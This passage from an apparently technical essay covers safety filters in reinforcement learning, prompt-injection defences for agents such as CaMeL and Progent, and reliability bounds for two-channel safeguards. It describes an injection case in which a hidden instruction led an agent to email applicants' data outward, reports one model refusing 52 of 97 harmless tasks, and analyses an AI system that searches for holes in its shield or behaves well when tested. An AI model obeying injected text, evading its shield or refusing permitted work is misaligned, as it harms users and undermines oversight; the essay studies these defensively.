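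A safe fallback also has to work when many units halt together. A thousand successful halts by one car are almost no evidence that a thousand cars can halt safely in the same hour. After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that "if you get a response to a blackout wrong," regulators should require some proof that the company can handle an earthquake. So far the public evidence consists largely of plans. California's utilities regulator notes that Waymo supplied further information in May on its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, after the regulator's staff asked for more (CPUC, 2026). A drill with a large part of the fleet, overloaded assistants and no mobile network would show whether such procedures work.

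In a new domain, the advocates would have a strong case if a system passed these tests at the scale of its intended use, with a fallback that shared few parts with the main controller. The sceptics would be right about any task where stopping and continuing would both exceed the risk limit at some point, if engineers could not prevent this by reordering the work or keeping a simpler service ready.

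## How much performance the restrictions cost in control and reinforcement learning

Even with a reliable fallback, a machine may be too slow or too conservative to be worth using. Researchers in control and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, measure this loss of performance by comparing the restricted system's reward with that of an unrestricted one, counting how often the safeguard overrides the controller, or calculating what share of the permitted states the system can still use. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) counts the action choices that remain open while the system meets its specification under every model.

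The usual name in control for a safeguard that changes unsafe actions just before the machine carries them out is a *safety filter*.

### A trolley on a rail

Suppose a trolley has to carry loads along a 25-metre rail with a solid stop at the far end. Its motor can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 m/s². A slope or a shifting load might also push it forwards by up to W m/s², so W sets the width of the credal set. In fact the rail is level and nothing pushes the trolley, but the engineers haven't shown this yet. At a distance x from the stop, the filter allows a speed v only if full braking would still work against the largest push:

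v² ≤ 2 × (1 − W) × x.

With no filter, the fastest trip takes 7.1 seconds and ends in a crash, because the trolley accelerates all the way. The fastest safe trip takes 10.0 seconds, half of it spent braking. The table shows what happens as W grows. The last column is for an untrained controller that always accelerates. Whenever this controller reaches the filter's limit, the fallback brakes the trolley to a standstill and then returns control.

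| Largest push allowed for, W (m/s²) | States still usable | Fastest trip the filter allows | Trip with the untrained controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10.6 s | 14.1 s |
| 0.5 | 47% | 12.2 s | 19.3 s |
| 0.8 | 30% | 17.3 s | 31.5 s |
| 0.95 | 15% | 32.4 s | 63.2 s |
| 1 | 0% | never starts | never starts |

(A state here is a position and a forward speed of up to 7.1 m/s, the most the trolley could reach on this rail.)

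At W = 0.5, the untrained controller takes 12.2 seconds longer than the trip that ends in a crash. The difference has three parts.

- The *safety loss* is performance that was only available unsafely, here 2.9 seconds.
- The *conservatism loss* is safe performance that the filter blocks because it allows for pushes that never come, here 2.2 seconds.
- The *interaction loss* comes from a controller that works badly with its filter, here by repeatedly stopping and starting, and amounts to 7.1 seconds.

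The trip nearly triples in length, from 7.1 to 19.3 seconds, but a study that reported only those two times would obscure the differences between the losses involved. Nobody should want to recover the safety loss, and better training could remove the interaction loss. Advocates and sceptics mainly disagree about the conservatism loss, which grows slowly at first and then steeply. Allowing for a push of half the braking power makes the trip 22 per cent longer, while allowing for 95 per cent of it more than triples its length. The size of this loss therefore depends heavily on how wide the credal set must be to represent the uncertainty honestly.

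The share of usable states is a poor guide to lost performance. In one control problem in *Fuz-RL* (2026), a controller can keep only 23.6 per cent of the permitted states safe under the worst disturbances. We can't tell from this figure how much reward the other states offered, or how many of them any controller could have kept safe.

### A quadrotor with one certified region

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three kinds of safeguard in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or for the fallback's action. Projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. Masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor hovering under random disturbances. The team trained five algorithms, ten times each, for every configuration. All the safeguards used the same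 certified region, and no agent with a safeguard broke the safety limits.

Averaged over the algorithms, replacement gave higher rewards on the quadrotor than projection or masking did. The results below are for one common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), choosing from a fixed list of actions. "Penalty" means the agent lost some reward during training each time the safeguard intervened. Rewards closer to zero are better.

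| Safeguard | Average reward | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | −0.11 | – |
| random replacement, penalty | −0.11 | 0% |
| random replacement | −0.13 | 2% |
| fallback's action, penalty | −0.19 | 1% |
| projection, penalty | −0.24 | 2% |
| masking | −0.25 | – |
| fallback's action | −0.34 | 41% |
| projection | −0.34 | 46% |

The unrestricted agent stayed within the limits in these tests, so the safety loss was about zero. Random replacement with a penalty earned just as much, so the certified region wasn't too small for the task either. The other safeguards worked with the same region, which means that their lower rewards are mostly interaction losses. (The averages cover 30 test episodes and the results varied a lot, so the small differences mean little.)

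Performance also depended on which actions the agent learned from. In one version of random replacement, the algorithm recorded the safe action as if the agent had chosen it. The safeguard then overrode 82 per cent of actions, and the average reward fell to −0.42. PPO assumes that its data come from its own policy, but most of these actions came from the safeguard. Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers similarly became dependent on their fallback.

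Comparing reward with that of an unrestricted agent can overstate the benefit of safeguards when the unrestricted agent is bad at the task. With three other algorithm versions, the unrestricted agents scored between −0.86 and −0.90 and had violation rates of at least 94 per cent, while agents with safeguards scored between −0.15 and −0.44. The gap mainly shows that the unrestricted agents couldn't hover.

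Hovering is also a favourable task for a safeguard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out that in such balancing tasks the certified region is centred on the state the agent is trying to reach. A delivery drone rewarded for flying fast between buildings would face a conflict between reward and safety.

### Learners that get no signal from their filter

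Projection does so badly without a penalty because it can turn different unsafe actions into the same safe one, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. Suppose the safe steering angles for a car are −10 to 10 degrees, and the best angle is 2. Projection turns proposals of 12 and 40 degrees into 10 degrees, so both earn the same reward. A learner that proposes 40 degrees gets no signal to move towards 12, although that would bring it closer to the best angle. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction provides that signal by making 40 degrees score worse than 12.

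Markgraf and colleagues studied two ways of connecting a filter to a learner. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the learner sees only the results of its corrected actions. It can also be part of the policy, so that the training algorithm calculates how the correction depends on the action the learner proposed. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable reward is the same either way, so any difference between the two in an experiment is an interaction loss.

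The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy management, with seven training runs per configuration. For an algorithm with a deterministic policy, putting the filter inside the policy caused several runs to fail, especially in the more complex tasks. Filters in the environment caused no such failures. The best version of the filter inside the policy, which used an extra training signal for large corrections, did at least as well as the penalised filter in the environment on all four tasks, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

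Penalties can also lower performance. In the navigation task, the shortest route passes close to obstacles, so the best safe action often lies at the filter's limit. In that task, a penalty slightly lowered the performance of an algorithm with a random policy. On the pendulum, a large penalty could lower performance significantly. Markgraf and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and plotted the best one for each case, so an engineer who can't run such a search should expect somewhat worse results.

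*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence of interaction losses. Unmodified safeguards reduced performance even where the best action was safe. Adding a regularising term to the projection method's training made it perform about as well as training without a safeguard. For robot arms, *X-Safe* (2026) avoids projection because projection often makes learning and deployment unstable. It instead corrects each action along the direction that the policy proposed.

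### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive safety filter need not lower the best safe performance. Let Ω be the system's winning region, the set of states from which some policy can keep it safe forever. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in Ω. A *perfect filter* leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

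With a perfect filter, the system never fails during training, whatever actions the learner proposes. An algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. If the trained policy keeps using the same filter, its long-run reward approaches that of the best policy that never fails.

The central step of the proof is short. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter carries out when the learner proposes a in state s, and Q(s, a) for the expected future reward of an action. Then

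max over all actions a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of Q(s, a).

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. In every state, a learner that may propose any action therefore has the same effective choices as a planner restricted to safe actions. So both problems have the same equation for the best achievable reward, and that equation has only one solution.

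The theorem assumes that Ω is not empty, that training starts inside it, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Above all, it assumes a perfect filter, so the conservatism loss is zero. The interaction loss disappears only as training approaches the optimum. The safety loss remains, and the trolley still needs 10.0 seconds instead of 7.1. Oh and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and performance as "not inherent", which is true only in comparison with other safe systems.

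The experiments tested two filters on a simulated car. In one task, the car drives to a goal past four pillars. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The stricter filter simulates each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback, and allows the action only if the car comes to a stop. It let no violations through in five training runs on each task. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety. Some violations occurred with it, but fewer than with the two comparison methods, which had no filter.

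Both filters gave final rewards at least as high as those of the comparison methods. On the circle, the car learned faster and earned a significantly higher reward with the stricter filter than with no filter. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting its training on collisions with the wall. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues likewise cites several studies where enforcing safety improved performance because safety and the task favored the same behavior.

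### Why a wide credal set breaks the assumptions

A filter for a wide credal set usually can't be perfect, because it also blocks actions that are dangerous only under false models. At W = 0.5, the trolley's filter blocks speeds that are safe on a level rail. Galesloot and colleagues prove a general version of this for their shields. With high probability, the worst-case chance of reaching the goal safely, calculated from the intervals, is no higher than the true chance, so an action can meet the limit in reality and still fail the filter's test.

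The equation in the proof still holds if "safe" is replaced by "certified", as long as the filter can output every certified action and no others, and these actions keep the system in the certified region. The learner then approaches the best certified policy, which gives the trolley a trip of 12.2 seconds at W = 0.5. Training can therefore remove the interaction loss but not the conservatism loss. If the credal set is so wide that the certified region is empty, there is no certified policy to learn.

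More data can narrow the set, but a filter that changes as data come in breaks the assumption that the environment is fixed, at least until the filter stops changing. Brorholt and colleagues also consider an optimistic shield, which judges each action by the most favourable model. This encourages exploration but gives up the worst-case bound.

Allowing some risk doesn't restore the theorem either, because the shield may still have to block some safe policies, as Heck and colleagues proved. A shield can still be "saturated", meaning that allowing any further policy would break the limit. There are generally many saturated shields, and each permits different policies. A designer who picks one without knowing the task may accidentally rule out the best policy.

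Experiments have found that performance drops when restrictions are stricter than necessary, but they seldom separate this loss from other effects. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a filter for a cart that balances a pole, then left out a regularising term that had kept the filter from being too restrictive. Without the term, the filter still worked well, but control performance was weaker.

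Caution can also improve performance when the model is poor. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats situations unlike its training data as failures, so it has to avoid more of the state space when it has less data. But filters without this precaution did much worse when data were scarce, because they relied on a model that was often wrong. Comparing a cautious filter only with one that has perfect information would miss this benefit.

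*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tests how robust its filter is to changes in physics. The researchers took 100 successful runs in which a person controlled the robot remotely, and replayed the same commands through the filter under 20 physical settings. In 77 of the 100 runs, the robot avoided failure in every setting. The filter had the lowest failure rate among methods that still completed some tasks, which suggests that at least one other method avoided failure by completing no tasks.

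*Fuz-RL* gives different weights to different levels of uncertainty to avoid excessive caution. It reports a safety rate of 97 per cent, whereas methods that ignored uncertainty risked crossing the safety boundary 32.6 per cent of the time. This is a good compromise for many purposes, but a 3 per cent failure rate would be far too high for a machine that can kill people.

### Testing the price of an honest credal set

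These experiments don't settle the dispute, because the researchers chose the uncertainty themselves. Krasowski and colleagues drew the quadrotor's disturbances from the same set that the certificate covered, so the true behaviour was always inside the credal set and nobody had to work out how wide the set needed to be to contain it. They also compared different safeguards while keeping the disturbance set fixed, so their comparison gives one point on a curve like the trolley's.

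The machines were also simple. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six, and one step of the method takes too much computation for much larger systems. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to complex machines, because engineers can describe such a machine with a few variables and treat everything else as a disturbance. That may well preserve safety, but a larger disturbance widens the credal set, and the benchmark didn't measure how much performance is lost as a result.

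Oh and colleagues' filters can handle richer observations, since their car receives 40 or 72 sensor readings. But they trained the filters in the same simulator they used for the tests, and their car is safe as soon as it stops, whereas an aircraft or an insulin pump can't be made safe just by stopping.

A better experiment would use a physical machine whose behaviour is partly unknown, such as a drone that carries unfamiliar loads in gusty wind. One team would build a series of increasingly wide credal sets from recorded flights, using a statistical rule fixed in advance. Another team would choose the test loads and weather. For each set, the researchers would report the trained drone's reward and estimate the best certified reward, the best safe reward and the best reward without a filter. The three losses are the differences between successive figures in that list. The researchers would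 also report how often the drone behaved in a way that the set had excluded.

If the narrowest set that covered every test flight still allowed 90 per cent of the best safe reward, the advocates would have a strong case for that kind of machine, though a limited number of flights could miss rare conditions. The sceptics would be right about that kind of machine if the drone could barely leave the ground under any set wide enough to cover the tests. Repeating the experiment on machines with more moving parts would show whether the performance loss grows with complexity.

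## How much restricted tools and permissions cost software agents

A drone's engineers can build a credal set from recorded gusts of wind, but past emails put no limit on what a stranger may write next. Developers of agents that read email therefore often assume nothing about the text and restrict which tools the agent may use and where it may send data.

The main threat is *indirect prompt injection*, in which a language model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or file it reads. Many researchers measure defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks and 35 goals for an attacker. It simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. A good defence stops the attacks and still lets the agent complete the tasks.

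### A plan that a message cannot change

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A planner language model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

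In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

1. The planner writes a program with three calls: read the channel, get Bob's address from the quarantined model, and send the message to that address.
2. The interpreter reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable. The planner never sees them.
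3. The quarantined model extracts an address, and the interpreter labels it as untrusted.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the labels on the recipient and the text and then allows or blocks the call.

Suppose an attacker posts instructions in the channel to send the channel's whole history to Eve. The instructions may mislead the quarantined model, but it can only return a value for the address. At worst, it returns Eve's address, and Eve learns that there is a meeting at 3pm.

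A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would also prevent this, but it would block the message even when there is no attacker, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would have to type in the address or approve the call.

### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the central guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the developers add policies, the interpreter also checks the data in each call. These guarantees hold whatever the untrusted text contains and however badly the quarantined model behaves.

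An attacker can still falsify a summary or a price, as long as the policies allow the result to be used. If the plan has branches, untrusted text can determine which branch the agent takes. The user's request may be harmful, or the planner may misunderstand it. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter being correct, and Peters-Gill and colleagues accept a criticism that the current interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values.

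The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to three agents running GPT-5.2 and told the group to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a call that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

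Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool.

### Two sources of lost performance

The 2025 survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tests from autumn 2026 found larger losses in performance, and they help separate the effect of a fixed plan from that of data policies.

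Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the fixed plan affects task completion by running CaMeL without any data policies. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator and four specialised agents help to manage industrial equipment. On average across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points.

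Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with data policies on AgentDojo's harmless tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and without any attacks. In the table, blocked tasks are those that CaMeL's policies stopped. They include nine tasks that passed only under the team's own variant of CaMeL.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed | Blocked | Plan failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
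| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 26 | 22 |

The policies blocked more than a quarter of the tasks even though nobody was attacking. Banking and Slack had the highest share of blocks, probably because agents there often look up where to send money or messages, as with Bob's address. The experiment had no unrestricted agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the 22 failures came from having to plan in advance. A single approval from a person might have rescued many of the blocked tasks, but the experiment didn't test this.

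The team's variant, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before the agent makes any calls. It translates the program into a finite-state model and searches for a path that breaks a policy. If it finds one, the planner can use that path to repair the plan. Checking in advance avoids stopping an agent halfway through a job, but the check can't use facts known only at run time, such as who has access to a file. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of the 28 policies that the team tried to reproduce.

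### Permissions that change during the task

Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". CaMeL's planner can't write a useful program for this because it has no access to the email's contents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to present a more flexible system based on rules about tool names and arguments.

At the start, Progent allows only a search for Alice's email. The email asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so a language model proposes rules that also allow the agent to read messages and post to Slack. A logic solver checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones blocked. These do, so they need approval. A later change that limits Slack posts to the user's own account takes effect at once because it only removes permissions. If one of the messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to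 Eve, a rule allowing that would again need approval, and the user can refuse.

The guarantee is that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of rule changes needed it.

The table compares published results. "Attacks" gives the share that succeeded without and with the defence.

| Defence and date | Benchmark and model | Attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
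| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent, 2025 | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about as many |
| Progent, 2025 | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | about as many |
| CaMeL, September 2026 | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | none tried | 49 of 97, no comparison |
| CaMeL, October 2026 | MultiAgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | substantially fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, October 2026 | MultiAgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0.0% | generally slightly fewer still |
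| CaMeL, October 2026 | AssetOpsBench, five models | none tried | 21.6 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, October 2026 | AssetOpsBench, five models | none tried | 24.8 points fewer |

(ASB, the Agent Security Bench, covers ten kinds of agent. MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents.)

Progent appears to hinder agents much less, but its figures are little help in judging its guarantee. Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically in these runs to simulate a careless user. Progent guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, which rules out nothing when every request is approved, so the results mainly show how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

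Progent also doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong, and that attacks on the agent's text output remain possible.

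*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies permission rules like Progent's separately from methods that track information. The difference matters when an agent may email someone but may not send them certain content. A rule that permits email to any colleague also permits an email that tells one colleague another's salary. CaMeL can block that email if the label on the salary lists who may read it.

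### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's model Claude classified 0.8 per cent of the calls, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. By contrast, Waghmare and Sufi put more than half of the tools that do more than read in their least reversible class. The two findings are compatible because agents can have many such tools but seldom use them.

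If this share is right, asking a person before each irreversible call would rarely interrupt an agent. It would also cover the few actions that can account for most of the expected lasting harm, as the emails did in the earlier example of 200 actions.

The 0.8 per cent is a rough estimate. Claude judged each call separately and could not see whether a series of reversible calls added up to something irreversible. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make many small edits count for more in the sample. Some calls were probably tests with no real consequences. Anthropic reports that a human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of calls, but its checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

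People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and in over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. A user who is monitoring the agent can reverse a bad edit to a file, but can't stop an email that the agent has already sent.

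A *sandbox* limits an agent to certain files and network connections and lets it act within those limits without asking, so it needs fewer approvals. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that its sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. At that rate, someone who would otherwise spend 500 minutes a day answering prompts would spend 80. Anthropic measured its own product among its own staff, so other users may save less.

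Fewer approval prompts may also make the remaining ones more effective, since Anthropic warns in its documentation that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they approve. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says its automatic classifier needs to review only a small share of agent actions because allowlists and sandboxing already cover many commands. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic now argues for fixed limits on files, networks and execution instead of relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards, though some of its earlier designs failed through channels they permitted.

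### From access to harm

Like other action envelopes, access limits can give an informative bound without a detailed model of the world. If the interpreter is correct, the bound on unauthorised calls is zero, whatever anyone writes to the agent. But the bound covers only what the agent can reach, and harm depends on what happens afterwards.

Let V be the event that the agent makes a call or transfers data against the rules. Then

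P(harm) ≤ P(V) + P(harm without V).

The certificate limits only P(V). Suppose engineers allow for faults in the interpreter and bound P(V) at 0.0001, and the agent is allowed to send emails whose upper probability of harm is 0.9. The bound on harm is then 0.9001, and even a perfect interpreter would lower it only to 0.9.

Bounding the second term requires an argument about the permitted actions. Suppose a shop's agent may issue at most 20 refunds a day, each of up to £50. The shop can't lose more than £1,000 a day through these refunds, whatever anyone writes to the agent. If the shop counts only larger losses as harm, the limit on access also bounds this kind of harm. Limits on access can bound privacy harm in the same way if harm means that a customer's address reaches someone the policy doesn't allow to read it.

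Suppose the agent emails a customer dangerous advice about a gas heater. The agent is allowed to send email, the recipient is correct and no private data has leaked, so no rule applies. The shop could have a person check each answer, or let the agent choose only from replies staff have already approved. Either would help bound the harm, but checking takes time, and an agent limited to approved replies can't answer unusual questions.

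Anthropic warns that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that one with permission to edit a project can still damage its code.

### Tasks lost and tasks delayed

CaMeL fails on tasks in which the agent has to discover what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. An unrestricted agent can add a call when a result is unexpected, whereas CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its plan. In some cases, an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

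Other tasks only take longer. A user can supply Bob's address or approve the permissions that Alice's email requires. CaMeL's planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, but developers can document this once for each set of tools.

The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each click can change what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it by having the planner write a complete program with loops and branches in advance. The quarantined model describes each screenshot as the program runs. The agent can respond to a pop-up window, for example, only if the planner has written a branch for it.

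### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by an average of 13.4 points. The average drop across all five models was 21.6 points, so the other three lost about 27 on average. Stronger models probably lose less because they write programs that anticipate more of what can happen. But this is a sample of only five models, and on MultiAgentDojo the drop did not shrink steadily as capability rose. Fable 5's results there are also hard to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

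Tests without CaMeL give only limited evidence that stronger models need it less. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, while none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.5 extends to 0.4 per cent, and at that rate an agent that met 1,000 independent attacks would have a 98 per cent chance of falling for at least one. Attackers can also adapt, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. With a correct interpreter, repeated attempts don't weaken CaMeL's guarantee.

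No planner, however capable, can know what instructions Alice's email will contain. It could write a program with a branch for each of the 24 tools in AgentDojo's office setting and have the email's contents determine which branches run. The agent might then complete the task, and the program would still satisfy control-flow integrity. But anyone who could alter the email could choose any of the tools, and only the data policies could block the calls. Researchers who report that a stronger model has narrowed the gap should therefore also report how many sequences of tool calls untrusted text can select.

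## Whether the certified limits hold in practice

A certificate bounds harm only for the actions that someone wrote down, but the system may be able to take others if, for example, CaMeL's interpreter has a bug.

### The floor under a certificate

Suppose a certificate shows that an agent confined to its permitted tools will cause serious harm within a year with probability at most 0.000001. The engineers can't exclude a probability of 0.001 that the confinement fails during that year. Write A for the event that all the certificate's assumptions hold. Under every world model that the evidence allows,

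P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A).

The upper probability of harm is therefore at most the bound that applies when all the assumptions hold, plus the upper probability that at least one of them fails, which here totals 0.001001. Making the proven bound a thousand times smaller would lower this total only to about 0.001, whereas halving the risk that the confinement fails would almost halve it. The failure probabilities of separate assumptions also add up, so with ten assumptions that may each fail with probability 0.0001, the total can't fall below 0.001.

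*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this equation to expert reports on catastrophes. In its example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. The report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

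The chance of harm after a failure can be low in that example because a flawed safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous. But an agent that gets out of its confinement can use its unrestricted action set, whose bound is close to 1. If a further barrier would still keep the agent on a machine with no network connection and no valuable data, the engineers might be able to defend a figure of 0.01 for the chance of harm after a failure, and the floor would fall to 0.00001.

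Careful arguments can still be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. These are rough comparisons for an engineering proof, and a proof checker removes most calculation errors.

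A proof doesn't remove errors in the model it relies on. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in Java's standard library that remained for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. The routine added two numbers whose sum could exceed the largest integer it could store. A proof that assumed ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, would have missed the bug.

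### A complex channel and a simple one

A second safeguard lowers the minimum risk, but two complex safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are hard, and each of two programs fails in a tenth of the hard ones and never elsewhere. Each program fails with probability 0.001, so multiplying would give 0.000001 for both failing at once. The true probability is 0.0001, even if the programs fail independently within the hard situations.

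Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by pairing a complex channel with a simple one. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

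Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail critically, however long it is used. p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. The pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

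The independence argument is as follows. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same for every demand. Once the values of p_A and p_B are given, learning that the simple channel is imperfect says nothing about whether the complex one will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

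With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001. Nobody has to know which demands are hard.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in a test, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes of failure that the channels share. They suggest C = 0.00001, which raises the total to about 0.00002. If both channels were improved until p_A and p_B were 0.0001, the product would be negligible, but the total would stay just above 0.00001.

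British assessors commonly refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, because some doubt about its basic requirements always remains. Certifying a failure probability of 0.000001 for an AI system requires more confidence than these assessors usually allow.

The product bound also needs a second channel that could plausibly be perfect, a condition that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues repeat in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a fixed region. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can detect that it is leaving and steer it back without machine learning. A self-driving car's guard usually needs machine learning to recognise pedestrians, so nobody can credibly claim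 that it is perfect. The same is true of a neural network that screens an agent's emails. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI speculative, but they recommend simple guards like the aircraft's because the guard's certificate doesn't require trust in the AI system.

### A controller that searches for holes

Suppose the complex channel is a capable AI system, which fails when it proposes something harmful, and the simple channel is a shield that checks its proposals. Does the product bound still hold if the AI system searches for weaknesses in the shield?

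The pessimistic assumption still holds, since it already treats an imperfect shield as useless. But independence fails, because a system that makes harmful proposals only after finding a hole in the shield will make them more often if there is a hole to find. Tests may also give a misleading value for p_A, because the system may not have found a hole yet or may behave well when it detects a test.

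What remains is

P(harm ever gets through the shield) ≤ p_B,

which holds whatever the AI system does, because a perfect shield blocks every harmful proposal. With the figures above, the bound is 0.01, a thousand times worse than the product. The table compares the two cases over many proposals.

| Proposals | Bound if harmful proposals are random | Bound if the system searches for holes |
| --- | --- | --- |
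| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.00095 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(The middle column assumes that separate proposals are independent, and both columns leave out common causes.)

An agent that makes thousands of proposals a day would soon lose the benefit of a low p_A even if it never searched, so its bound depends almost entirely on p_B. Littlewood and Rushby think that assessors could credibly put p_B between 0.01 and 0.0001. The best bound against a searching system is therefore about 0.0001, though it covers the shield's whole working life.

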